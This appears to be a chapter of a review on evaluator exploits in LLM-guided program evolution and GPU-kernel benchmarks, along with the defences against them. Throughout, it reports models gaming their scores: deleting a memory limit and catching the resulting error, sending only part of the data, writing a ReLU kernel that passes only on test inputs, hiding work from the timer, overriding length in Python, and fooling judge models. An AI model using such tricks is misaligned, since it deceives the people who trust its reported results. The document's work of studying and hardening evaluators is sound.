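Cheng and colleagues observed that reward hacking was more frequent, and harder to notice, when the LLM could rewrite the whole file than when it could only apply diffs to a marked section. They describe two examples but don't give counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

One problem was to place several language models on a group of GPUs without exceeding each GPU's memory. In a full rewrite, the LLM deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Using the missing variable would normally have stopped the program with an error, but the new code caught the error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied.

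That exploit worked only because the LLM made both changes, the deletion and the error handling. The LLM didn't necessarily plan it. Programmers often write code that catches errors and continues, and a model trained on their code will do the same. Such error handling makes LLM-written exploits harder to spot than the crashes that random edits tend to cause.

The other example was a program for sending data between cloud providers. The LLM was supposed to improve only the function that chose the route. When given the whole file, it also changed the code that sent the data so that only some of the data was sent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

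In both cases, a diff limited to the marked section could not have changed the code that mattered. This suggests that which code an edit can change is more important than the size of the edit. The mutation in Poudel and colleagues' cache policy removed only five characters, `[-k:]`, but disabled the compression completely. Small edits also produced most of GenProg's wrong patches.

Restricting the LLM to diffs also has a drawback, because some improvements need a new structure. Cheng and colleagues advise starting with diffs and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They set ShinkaEvolve to ask for a diff 60% of the time, a full rewrite 30% and a combination of two programs the other 10%.

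### Reading what the search returns

Google DeepMind's researchers have presented readable results as an advantage of both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. They wrote in the FunSearch paper that the system's programs tend to be easier to interpret than raw solutions. AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres, which they preferred to one learned by a neural network, partly because engineers could interpret and debug the code.

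Both claims are plausible, but they compare evolved programs with weak alternatives. A program that constructs a mathematical object is likely to be more informative than a long list of the object's elements, and almost any code is easier to inspect than a neural network's weights. Neither claim is about whether the evolved code is as easy to follow as code a person would have written for the same job.

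Cheng and colleagues say that they "readily understood the generated solutions" in all their case studies and identified the main ideas. But they are experts who had chosen the problems, and identifying a program's main idea is easier than checking every branch. The table shows the average number of lines they measured across the ten problems, which suggests how much there was to check.

| System or model | Average length |
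|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 262 lines |
| GEPA | 406 lines |
| ShinkaEvolve | 458 lines |
| Gemini 3 (all three systems) | 289 lines |
| GPT-5 (all three systems) | 461 lines |

These programs are much longer than the binary searches or the Scrabble scorer in earlier sections, but they don't show the runaway growth of classical GP. Cheng and colleagues give the length of the original program for two of the problems, about 400 lines each. The evolved versions averaged 565 to 624 lines on one problem and about 380 to 427 on the other, depending on the system. But classical bloat can take many generations to build up, and these runs lasted only 100 rounds. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how many of the lines have no effect.

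Extra length sometimes made programs worse. On a network problem, GPT-5's longer programs had memory errors that Gemini's shorter ones didn't. On a task with noisy data, OpenEvolve's 174-line program generalised better than GEPA's 868-line one.

One evolved scheduler shows what has become easier to read and what hasn't. It has to finish a computation before a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can take away at any moment, with expensive but reliable machines as a backup. The best published rule compares the computation's progress with a steady pace. If the computation has fallen behind, it must run now, on an expensive machine if necessary.

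The evolved rule saved 6% more on average and still met every deadline. Condensed, it has about 40 lines, while the published rule has fewer than 20. The variable `slack` is the time to spare, and `sealed` means the job must stay on an expensive machine until the cheap ones have been available for long enough. In an evolved GP program, these variables would have names like `x3` and `x7`.

But the rule also stores the history of available machines, whether it is sealed, how long it has used an expensive machine and how long it has waited. At least six adjustable margins determine when it switches. A reader can understand each line and still find it hard to predict what the program will do under bad conditions. The evolved binary search posed the same difficulty with `INDEX := M1`, whose meaning depended on values stored during earlier passes.

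### A complicated program with a small gain

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One run started from a simple existing probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers examined two of the best, one from early in the run and one from the end.

The simple early design takes several learned measurements of each token, finds the highest value of each anywhere in the text, and adds those values using learned weights. The researchers had independently invented nearly the same design. The final program also multiplies each measurement by a learned "gate", uses the lowest values as well as the highest, and adds two penalties during training.

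Late in the run, the best programs also acquired odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of their own prompts, which had asked the model for crazy ideas that nobody else would have. Comments can mislead readers about what evolved code does, which is a new hazard because classical GP programs have no comments.

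The table gives results on test data. A jailbreak here is an attack reworded to get past a model's safeguards.

| | Starting probe | Early program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Attacks missed in very long texts | 87.88% | 7.79% | 4.76% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 42.28% | 11.28% |

The evolved probes were better overall, but by a smaller margin than in the scores during the run. Kramár and colleagues attribute this partly to noise, because a probe's result depends on the random numbers used to start its training, and the search had favoured lucky results. They reduced the problem by training each design several times.

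The evolved probes became far better at finding attacks in long texts, which the score included. The score left out jailbreaks, and the early program was much worse at detecting them than the probe it came from. The final program recovered much of that loss but still missed more than four times as many jailbreaks as the starting probe. Each probe had its own threshold for raising an alarm, so the designs may not account for the whole difference.

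The final program's extra components reduced the overall error by another 0.34 percentage points. On public datasets about other subjects, such as ethics and news, the starting probe and the two evolved ones were almost equally accurate. A probe the researchers designed by hand had an overall error of 2.64%, not significantly different from the final program's. Someone maintaining one of these probes might reasonably choose a simpler design and accept a slightly higher error.

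### When people keep the search narrow

Poudel and colleagues' cache policy is much easier to read. It scores each token with a single formula:

score = 0.55 × local attention + 0.30 × neighbourhood attention + 0.15 × strongest attention

Attention here means how much the language model uses a token when it processes the text. The three terms measure the attention a token receives from the most recent part of the text, the attention the token and its neighbours receive, and the highest attention the token receives from any one part of the model's attention mechanism. The policy then keeps or discards tokens in blocks of 20.

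The researchers were mostly responsible for this simplicity. Their first three versions used a different set of five signals, and accuracy on a standard test rose from 76.9 to 83.0, then stalled at 83.6. A fourth version reached 85.5 but did very badly at stronger compression. They then reviewed 17 possible signals from the literature and built a new starting formula from three of them. Before evolution began, it scored about 91.2 at a much higher level of compression. Evolution changed two of the weights by 0.05 each, which raised the score by about 0.2.

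The LLM was free to rewrite the policy, but by then it had little left to do. This result is good for anyone who wants readable code, but it also shows that a short final program is weak evidence of what the search would produce with more freedom.

### Which problem gets easier

On present evidence, language models make evolved programs easier to read. Their programs have meaningful names and familiar structures, often use methods that a reader can look up, and contain little of the obvious junk that fills classical GP programs. This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from researchers describing their own results, and none of these studies measured how well independent readers understood the programs. The improvement is greatest for single lines and short functions, and much smaller for programs whose behaviour depends on many stored values and thresholds.

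Exploits remain about as much of a problem as before. An evaluator that doesn't count the experts or the tokens, or that treats a missing answer as a success, fails in the same way whether an LLM or random variation produces the candidate programs. None of these studies ran both against the same evaluator, so it is unknown whether LLMs find such gaps more often. But LLMs can find exploits that need several coordinated changes, and they write them as tidily as the rest of their code. A programmer would immediately notice a sorting function that returned an empty list, but might well miss an exploit in a few lines that catch an error and continue.

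## Making fitness tests harder to exploit

Most of the exploits described so far ended when someone added another check, such as a sixth test for nullhttpd or a count of the experts in the load balancer, after a run had exposed the gap. Designers can also protect an evaluator before a run, but each of the usual methods stops only some kinds of exploit.

### Stating the whole requirement

A sorting test has to check that the output is in order and also that it contains the same elements as the input. Other tasks have requirements like this that seem too obvious to write down.

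Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a loophole in an existing benchmark task. The task is to order database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. It has three workloads of 100 transactions, and the score is 1,000,000/(1 + running time). The evaluator checks that a schedule puts its transactions in a valid order, but not that it includes every transaction in the workload. The table shows the best program from each of three search strategies, which used the same language model and had 40 separate runs each.

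| Strategy | Transactions scheduled | Running time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with a program that scheduled one transaction per workload. At that rate, a single run would have a 5% chance of producing such a program, and three runs would have about a 15% chance.

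Those two runs also distort the averages. Single AdaEvolve runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

Oved and colleagues mainly study how researchers compare search methods. Most papers report one to three runs of a fixed length, and that choice can change which method wins. On a task of sending data between cloud providers, EvoX came last with one run and first when they took the best of 40. This reversal means that a gain from a single run is weak evidence for a method. It isn't evidence of overfitting, because they didn't use held-out data.

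A complete requirement would have ruled out the three-transaction schedule, regardless of which search method produced it. Even a complete requirement doesn't help if the evaluator tests too few inputs or if a candidate can tamper with the check.

### Varying the inputs

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In one version of KernelBench, the set of 250 GPU tasks, the test inputs were all between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever it had the same shape as the test input. The kernel passed, with a measured speed-up of 374 times.

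Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, caught this by also running each kernel on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Most of the kernels that failed did so on the negated inputs. Changing the shape of the input would not have exposed the ReLU kernel, because it switched to correct code for every other shape.

They did not vary the shapes, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is a legitimate way to make it faster. Sakana AI's replacement for KernelBench, robust-kbench, can test kernels on several shapes. Some of the kernels that Sakana AI evolved for simple operations lost performance on shapes that the search had not used, while those for a more complex image network stayed fast. Which inputs to vary therefore depends on what the user needs the program to handle.

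Testing on more inputs also helps. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared each kernel with the original on 1,000 random inputs because the usual five had proved insufficient.

### Why random tests weaken during a search

A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, like the Small or Large program with limits of 1,010 and 2,010, passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to one in a million takes about 13,800 tests.

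A one-in-a-million chance that a flawed program passes the test would be very reassuring if somebody had written and tested just one program. But a search tests many candidates and keeps whichever passes. If each flawed candidate has probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of N passes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses p = one in a million.

| Flawed candidates tested | Chance that at least one passes |
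|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 50,000 | 5% |
| 1.25 million | 71% |
| 5 million | 99% |

The third row is the size of a full run in the binary search experiment, with 250 programs over 5,000 generations.

This calculation assumes that every candidate has the same chance of slipping past the tests and that the outcomes are independent. Neither is true in evolution. Many candidates are copies or near-copies, which gives the search fewer separate chances. If the 1.25 million candidates were 12,500 different programs with 100 copies of each, and the tests never changed, the 71% would fall to about 1%.

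Selection has the opposite effect. It favours programs that fail few tests, and their children start out close to passing all of them. If this raised each candidate's chance to one in 100,000, a flawed program would almost certainly get through, and selection would then copy it. The 71% therefore only illustrates how fast the risk grows, and the figure for a real run could be much lower or higher.

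Drawing new tests for each generation helps, as Wolfson and colleagues found with their arrays. The program with a 37% chance of passing one set of 1,000 tests has a 0.7% chance of passing five new sets in a row. But new tests can't expose a fault on inputs the generator never produces. A million random numbers between 0 and 1 would not have included the negative number for which GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel gave the wrong output.

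### Protecting files, memory and the clock

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists four common exploits.

- The program calls an existing library routine instead of a new kernel.
- The program contains a new kernel but never calls it.
- The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads the right answer from memory that the reference program has just used.
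- The kernel does its work where the timer doesn't measure it.

The last of these is possible because a GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. Li and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring code. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels used extra streams to avoid the timer, which made the overall speed-up falsely appear to be 18 times. Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt weren't enough, and changed the evaluator to wait for every stream before stopping the clock.

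*SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 GPU problems, has a stricter evaluator. Each candidate runs in its own process. For every timed run, it receives a new copy of the inputs at a new memory address, because some candidates had stored their first answer and returned it whenever the address was the same. The evaluator also checks that its timing functions haven't been replaced. It bans extra streams completely, which also rules out some legitimate programs (*SOL-ExecBench*, 2026).

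Another approach is to let candidates change anything, then overwrite the parts used to measure them. In *Progress over Points* (2025), programs compete to train a small language model quickly, and the evaluator supplies its own data and error measure at run time, whatever the candidate's code specifies. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests agent-written kernels for another type of chip, states the general principle that the evaluator must control everything involved in the measurement.

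In LLM-guided evolution, designers often rely on markers around the section of code that the model may edit. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve doesn't enforce these markers when it applies a small edit, and that its default prompt doesn't mention them. Anyone who relies on such a limit should check that the system enforces it. Cheng and colleagues recommend removing any code the search doesn't need before allowing full rewrites, so that the model has less to break.

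Hardware limits provide one more check. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations of this kind per second, so no kernel can finish in less than about 0.14 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence suggests this calculation as a quick way to reject impossible results, though it won't catch a kernel that skips only a tenth of the work.

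Version 0.1 also makes many of the tasks bigger. The ReLU test used to take 0.013 milliseconds, so short that the delay in starting a kernel could hide any difference between a good kernel and a bad one. It now takes about 7 milliseconds.

Measures like these would have stopped the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files, but they don't stop a program that computes the wrong thing without tampering with the evaluator.

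### Tests the search never sees

Zhang and colleagues kept their three extra sets of inputs hidden from the models. They asked seven models for five versions of each kernel and counted the fastest correct one, without evolving any of them. They also turned on a fast mode for matrix multiplication in PyTorch, the software that the kernels had to beat. KernelBench had left this mode off, but a user can turn it on with one line of code.

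Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With both changes, they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, but GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven models.

Most of the fall came from the fairer comparison rather than from blocking cheating. On tasks that chain several operations together, the fast mode alone reduced GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests reduced it by only another 0.03. The hidden tests mattered more for single operations, where shortcuts like the ReLU one are easiest. There they reduced the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fast mode then reduced it to 0.90.

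Held-out tests catch programs that fit only the visible cases, but they don't reveal a flaw that both sets of tests share. More workloads of 100 transactions, for example, would never have exposed the schedulers that skipped most of the transactions.

Held-out tests also become less useful if a search uses their results to choose between candidates, because they are then part of the fitness function. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The safest practice is to run the held-out tests once, after the search has finished.

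### Comparison with another implementation

Every test needs a known correct answer. An independent program that already performs the task, even slowly, can supply answers for as many inputs as the designer wants. Kernel benchmarks use PyTorch for this.

The comparison of outputs has to be sensitive enough to detect errors. One KernelBench task multiplies each column of a large table by its own label, which is 1 or −1, and then averages a simple function of the results. A kernel by Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, applied the labels to the rows instead. On a 4 × 4 table, the right and wrong averages would typically differ by about 0.1. The benchmark's table has more than a billion entries, so the errors nearly cancel and the difference is typically about 0.00001. The evaluator allowed a difference of 0.001, and the kernel passed all of Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests.

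The reference program can also be poor. When Sakana AI ran its evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench tasks, the average speed-up was 3.13 times. It dropped to 1.49 after the researchers removed nearly 90 tasks they considered compromised. About 60 of those were removed only because a language model had judged the PyTorch reference program inefficient. Most of the others had outputs that barely varied, so a kernel could pass by returning nearly the same answer every time.

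In one compromised task, PyTorch multiplied a matrix by another that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. Sakana's kernel skipped the zeros and ran 51 times faster. This shortcut gives the right answer for any finite numbers, so it isn't an exploit in the same sense as the ReLU kernel. Li and colleagues present the same shortcut, with a speed-up of 64 times, as an example of what their system can do. The speed-up would help a real program that contained the same slow multiplication, but it is much less useful as evidence of skill at writing GPU code, because the gain comes from replacing inefficient reference code.

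The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects both real exploits and badly chosen tasks, and Sakana AI doesn't separate their effects. KernelBench v0.1 handled such tasks differently, repairing most of the faulty ones and keeping some odd operations that also occur in real networks.

### A reviewer between generations

These checks all test what a program does, but a reviewer can also examine how it does it. If the review comes before selection, programs the reviewer catches exploiting the fitness test can't leave descendants.

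*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper. One agent improves a program and the evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. The last column of the table gives the better result of two runs, and the other columns give averages over both. "History" means that agents could look up earlier attempts.

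| Model | History | Reviewer | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | no | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | no | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
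| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | no | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Without a reviewer, the larger model's programs reached scores above ten billion, so exploits clearly happened. The reviewer kept such scores out of the results but never improved the best valid score. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the larger model did better with the reviewer than without, but in the runs without the history, their figures for the two conditions are identical to five decimal places. Reviewing also used part of a fixed budget, so those runs tried fewer programs.

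Comparing each score with an upper bound is a much simpler check for this problem. The circles can't cover more area than the square, and for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. For 26 circles, the sum must therefore be below 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, which can't have removed a valid answer. A reviewer would be more useful on a problem where a false score looks plausible.

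They conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluator more often. That may be right, but they compared only two models on one problem. They also don't report how often the reviewer rejected a legitimate program or missed an exploit, so the percentages in the table show how often the reviewer suspected an exploit, not how often one occurred.

Other groups do report some error rates for their reviewers. When a kernel's score jumped, Li and colleagues asked a language model whether the kernel was cheating, giving it the three most similar cases from a collection of known exploits. The model caught more than 60% of the exploits. If it missed 40% of them and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one of five exploits getting past it would be 92%.

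Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the hidden tests and the fairer comparison.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

A manual review of the first six kernels cleared two, which had only specialised for the test's shapes, and counted the other four as exploits. One of those four is debatable. It computes the running product of a long row of numbers and stops when the product reaches zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. This is correct for finite numbers, because zero times any finite number is zero. Claude's explanation, that larger inputs would produce wrong zeros, is mistaken. GPT-5.5 gave the better reason that an infinite or undefined value later in the row would change PyTorch's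 answer.

Requiring the two models to agree also let errors through. Claude alone flagged eight kernels, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to be close enough to pass.

Reviewing source code can't catch every exploit. *SOL-ExecBench* describes programs that carried ready-made machine code disguised as text, so reviewers could not tell from the visible code what would run.

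Because reviewing every candidate takes more resources, designers may be tempted to review only the winners. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), only kernels that become the best of a run get extra robustness checks, while the others just have to pass the ordinary correctness test. After a change to automatic checking early in the run, the number of checks per accepted candidate fell from 0.66 to 0.27. In an evolutionary search, an unreviewed runner-up could become a parent of later programs.

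The search can also exploit a model that reviews candidates. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The search also fooled the model that scored the responses. A judge that compared responses with each other was harder to fool.

### Proof, and what it leaves open

A formal proof shows that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input, so a flawed program can't pass by working only on a sample of test inputs. Software called a proof checker can verify each step of the proof.

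The 14-node binary search is small enough to prove correct by hand. Its specification requires it to return a position that holds the key if the key is in the sorted array. Two facts remain true after every pass.

- The key is somewhere from M0 to M1.
- If M0 has moved, the element at M0 is smaller than the key, so the key must be above M0.

The distance between M0 and M1 starts at n − 1 and halves on each pass, rounding up when M0 moves and down when M1 moves. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ passes, the distance is 0 or 1. If it is 0, only one position is left. If it is 1, M0 must have moved, because rounding down every time would have brought the distance to 0. The key is therefore above M0, which leaves only M1. INDEX always equals M1 at the end of a pass, so the program returns the right position.

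This argument covers arrays of every length, while Wolfson and colleagues' tests stopped at 5,000. It would also have exposed the evolved searches that missed only the first or last key.

The proof also has gaps, because it covers only the behavior in the specification, which doesn't define what should happen if the key is missing. The proof also relies on M0 and M1 being whole numbers with no size limit. On a computer that stores them in 32 bits, their sum can overflow once an array has more than about a billion elements, which makes the midpoint wrong. An overflow also produced the false zeros in Feldt's aircraft simulator.

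An incomplete specification is more dangerous when a search selects programs for satisfying it. If the transaction task had required a proof that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, AdaEvolve's program could have met that requirement while still leaving out 297 of the 300 transactions.

None of the evaluators described above requires a proof. Proofs are hard to produce for large programs, and a proof that a kernel gives the right answer wouldn't show that it is fast. But a proof makes the result easier for a person to check. A sorting program's specification fits in two lines, however long and tangled the evolved code is, and someone who trusts the proof checker can read those two lines instead of the code.

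## What human inspection of generated code can catch

Someone who reads a program can in principle spot an exploit that every test misses. But in most well-documented cases, people read the code only after something else looked wrong, if they read it at all.

### How people found the known exploits

| Case | What exposed it | What the inspector needed |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files | Many perfect scores at once, then a reading of the programs | The code |
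| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Nearly perfect scores almost immediately | A sense of how hard the problem was, and access to the simulator |
| Krcah's toppling creatures | Jumps almost ten times as high as before | A view of the creatures moving |
| PHP patch that disabled single-character replacement | A reading of the patch by GenProg's own developers | Knowledge of what the deleted code was for |
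| Chaotic layers of rock | An outside specialist | Experience with seismic data |
| Sakana AI's GPU kernels | Outside users who checked the speed-ups | The published kernels and suitable hardware |
| GenProg's 414 patches | Outside researchers who reran the tests and read the patches | The patches, the tests and the evaluator |

A strange score is the easiest clue to check, but only someone who knows roughly what score to expect will recognize it. Feldt became suspicious because he thought the braking problem was hard. If he had thought it was easy, the same scores would have looked like success.

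Several papers had already analysed GenProg's published patches, but Qi and colleagues, who audited GenProg as outsiders, could find none that had systematically checked whether the patches were correct. Their audit did so, and it also uncovered a fault in the evaluator that nobody could have found by reading the patches, however readable they were. One line threw away the lower eight bits of the number that reports how a test run ended, so a crashed run could look like a successful one. This was one of the faults that let bad PHP patches through.

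An audit like this also depends on access to the patches. Qi and colleagues left out PAR, another prominent repair system, because they could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

### A wrong patch that was easy to follow

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, tested how well people understand GenProg's patches. They prepared 114 fragments of C code, each 50 lines long, from 32 defects in the programs used in GenProg's 2012 study. Each fragment contained the original buggy code, a developer's patch, a GenProg patch, or a GenProg patch with machine-generated comments describing what it changed.

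The 157 participants were 41 students and 116 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Fry and colleagues kept only the results of the 102 who met a minimum accuracy. Each participant saw 23 code fragments and answered one question about each, such as what value a variable has on a certain line or what conditions must hold for the program to reach that line. They had unlimited time but could not run the code.

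Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of patch, but the time people took to reach a correct answer did. They took 20.9% longer with developers' patches that had lasted than with the original code, and 10.6% less time with GenProg's patches that had added comments. GenProg's patches without those comments saved no time on average.

This was partly a comparison between two kinds of comment. The added comments described exactly what the patch changed, and Fry and colleagues asked about those changes. The developers' patches came with commit messages, which could be about something else. One function for saving files had a message about Kerberos, a login protocol, and participants answered only 20% of the questions about the function correctly. Fry and colleagues didn't try the automatic comments on developers' patches, so we can't tell from the study whether GenProg's code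 was easier to understand than the developers'.

Participants judged their own understanding poorly. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was only 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They cited descriptive variable names most often as a feature that makes code maintainable, but such names didn't predict whether people answered correctly. This is a reason for caution about code from language models, since good names are among its most visible improvements over code from classical GP. However, names may matter more in a large program than in a 50-line fragment.

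One patch in the study shows what the questions left out. A PHP function for comparing parts of two strings wrongly treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal. The developers fixed it by deleting three lines from that function. GenProg instead changed a helper function that trims unwanted characters, such as spaces, from a string. The original code for trimming the end worked like this.

```
for each character, from the last one backwards:
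    if it is unwanted: shorten the string by 1
    otherwise: stop
```

GenProg's version works like this.

```
shorten the string by 1
for each character, from the last one backwards:
    stop
```

Fry and colleagues call the two patches functionally equivalent because both passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. They did notice that GenProg's patch leaves a loop that does nothing. But as printed, the patched code removes exactly one character from the end of every string, whether or not it should be removed.

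| String | Correct length after trimming | Length with GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|
| "abc" | 3 | 2 |
| "abc" and one space | 3 | 3 |
| "abc" and three spaces | 3 | 5 |

One GenProg patch to PHP replaced a loop that trims a string with one that does nothing. It may have been accepted because GenProg's evaluator misread many PHP test results. The automatic comment on the new line reads "Do set len = len - 1", which is accurate but unhelpful. Participants were about 6% more accurate on a question about the patched code than on the same question about the original, since a loop that does nothing is easier to follow.

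Qi and colleagues object more generally that most of GenProg's patches just remove functionality, so it isn't surprising that people found the result easy to maintain. They also point out that nothing in the study indicates that any participant thought a patch was wrong, and they question the value of a test of understanding that doesn't expose obvious errors.

Fry and colleagues explicitly set correctness aside and relied on earlier evaluations of it. They didn't ask the participants whether the patches were right, so we can't tell from the study how many errors they would have found. The study does show that people can correctly answer a question about a line without anyone noticing that the patch around it is wrong. To notice the error in the trimming function, a reader has to know that the function should leave "abc" unchanged.

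### Asking people whether code is right

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014) suggests giving automatic patches to developers as hints, since developers can still judge whether a fix is correct. Recent experiments give some reason to doubt how reliably developers make that judgment.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point, such as that a list is sorted. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

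At those rates, if 10 out of 100 assertions were wrong, a programmer who accepted or rejected each one would reject about 5 of the wrong assertions and 23 of the right ones. About 5 of the remaining 72 would still be wrong. Review would cut the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7%, while discarding about a quarter of the right ones.

The experiment concerned assertions rather than programs. Some exploits are much easier to recognise than a subtly wrong assertion, so its results are more relevant to exploits that look like ordinary code.

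Warnings may not help much either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues with 76 participants, in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an outdated and insecure method. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts stopped participants from relying too much on ChatGPT. However, the paper also describes a study of 25 people in which Copilot improved security on the harder of two problems.

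Software reviewers have a similar difficulty when they don't know what the code is for. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs planted in short Python functions, including one in a binary search, every time. Four models also reviewed five functions with bugs that a reader could recognise only with knowledge of the subject. Each model reviewed each function five times without a specification, and detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. One of these functions used the wrong method to calculate a rate between two known rates. In an earlier round, Claude reviewed it five times, criticised the assumption that the data were sorted each time, and declared the method correct. These experiments are tiny, and Claude also proposed their design, but they fit the trimming example, where the code alone doesn't show what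 the function should do.

### Mathematicians at work with AlphaEvolve

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have an advantage over most reviewers because they often know roughly what a good answer would look like. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used interviews, messages and usage logs to follow 11 of them over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve.

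Each experiment needs a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. A language-model assistant drafts all three from a short request, and the user can edit them and try them out before starting a run that may last days. Participants generally expected the first draft to be wrong. One deliberately gave few details because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and then correct it.

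Much of the work was in choosing the score. One participant was looking for a small number of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, that together cut every edge of a shape. The score counted the hyperplanes, so a near miss earned no credit and the search soon had nothing to guide it. The participant suggested partial credit, for example a score of 5.1 for a solution with six hyperplanes that was close to working with five, but also pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Someone on the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

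The evolved programs were often more than 1,000 lines long, and participants rarely judged a run by reading them. They looked at how the score had changed and at the constructions the programs produced, such as sets of points or matrices, which were often drawn as pictures. Short AI-written summaries were vague but helped participants decide which programs to examine more closely. Some participants let a run continue after it had found a good answer, in case it found a simpler one.

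This works partly because a mathematical construction is a finished object, so a mathematician can check a set of points without knowing how the program found it. Judging code by its output is less reliable when the program has to work on new inputs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which people successfully checked data by looking at it and another in which doing so made them overconfident in wrong results.

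Exploits were frequent. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another described a program that created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. This is easy to do in Python.

```
class Answer(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

If an evaluator calls Python's `len` on an `Answer` with three elements, `len` returns 1,000. This exploit works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, because the evaluator runs code that the candidate supplies. One remedy is to run the candidate in a separate process, accept only plain numbers from it, and have the evaluator count them. Three lines like these would be easy to miss in a 1,000-line program, but anyone who looked at the construction would see that it had only three elements.

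Bäuerle and colleagues also built an automatic critic that checks each setup before the run starts. It is a language model prompted with descriptions of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. They report that it was effective at finding common weaknesses, but they give no detection rate and acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited. Unanticipated exploits still appeared during runs. Participants dealt with them by starting with short runs, watching what happened, closing the loophole and starting again.

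### More code than reviewers

These mathematicians could choose which results to study closely, but a software company has to decide what to do about every change to its code. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

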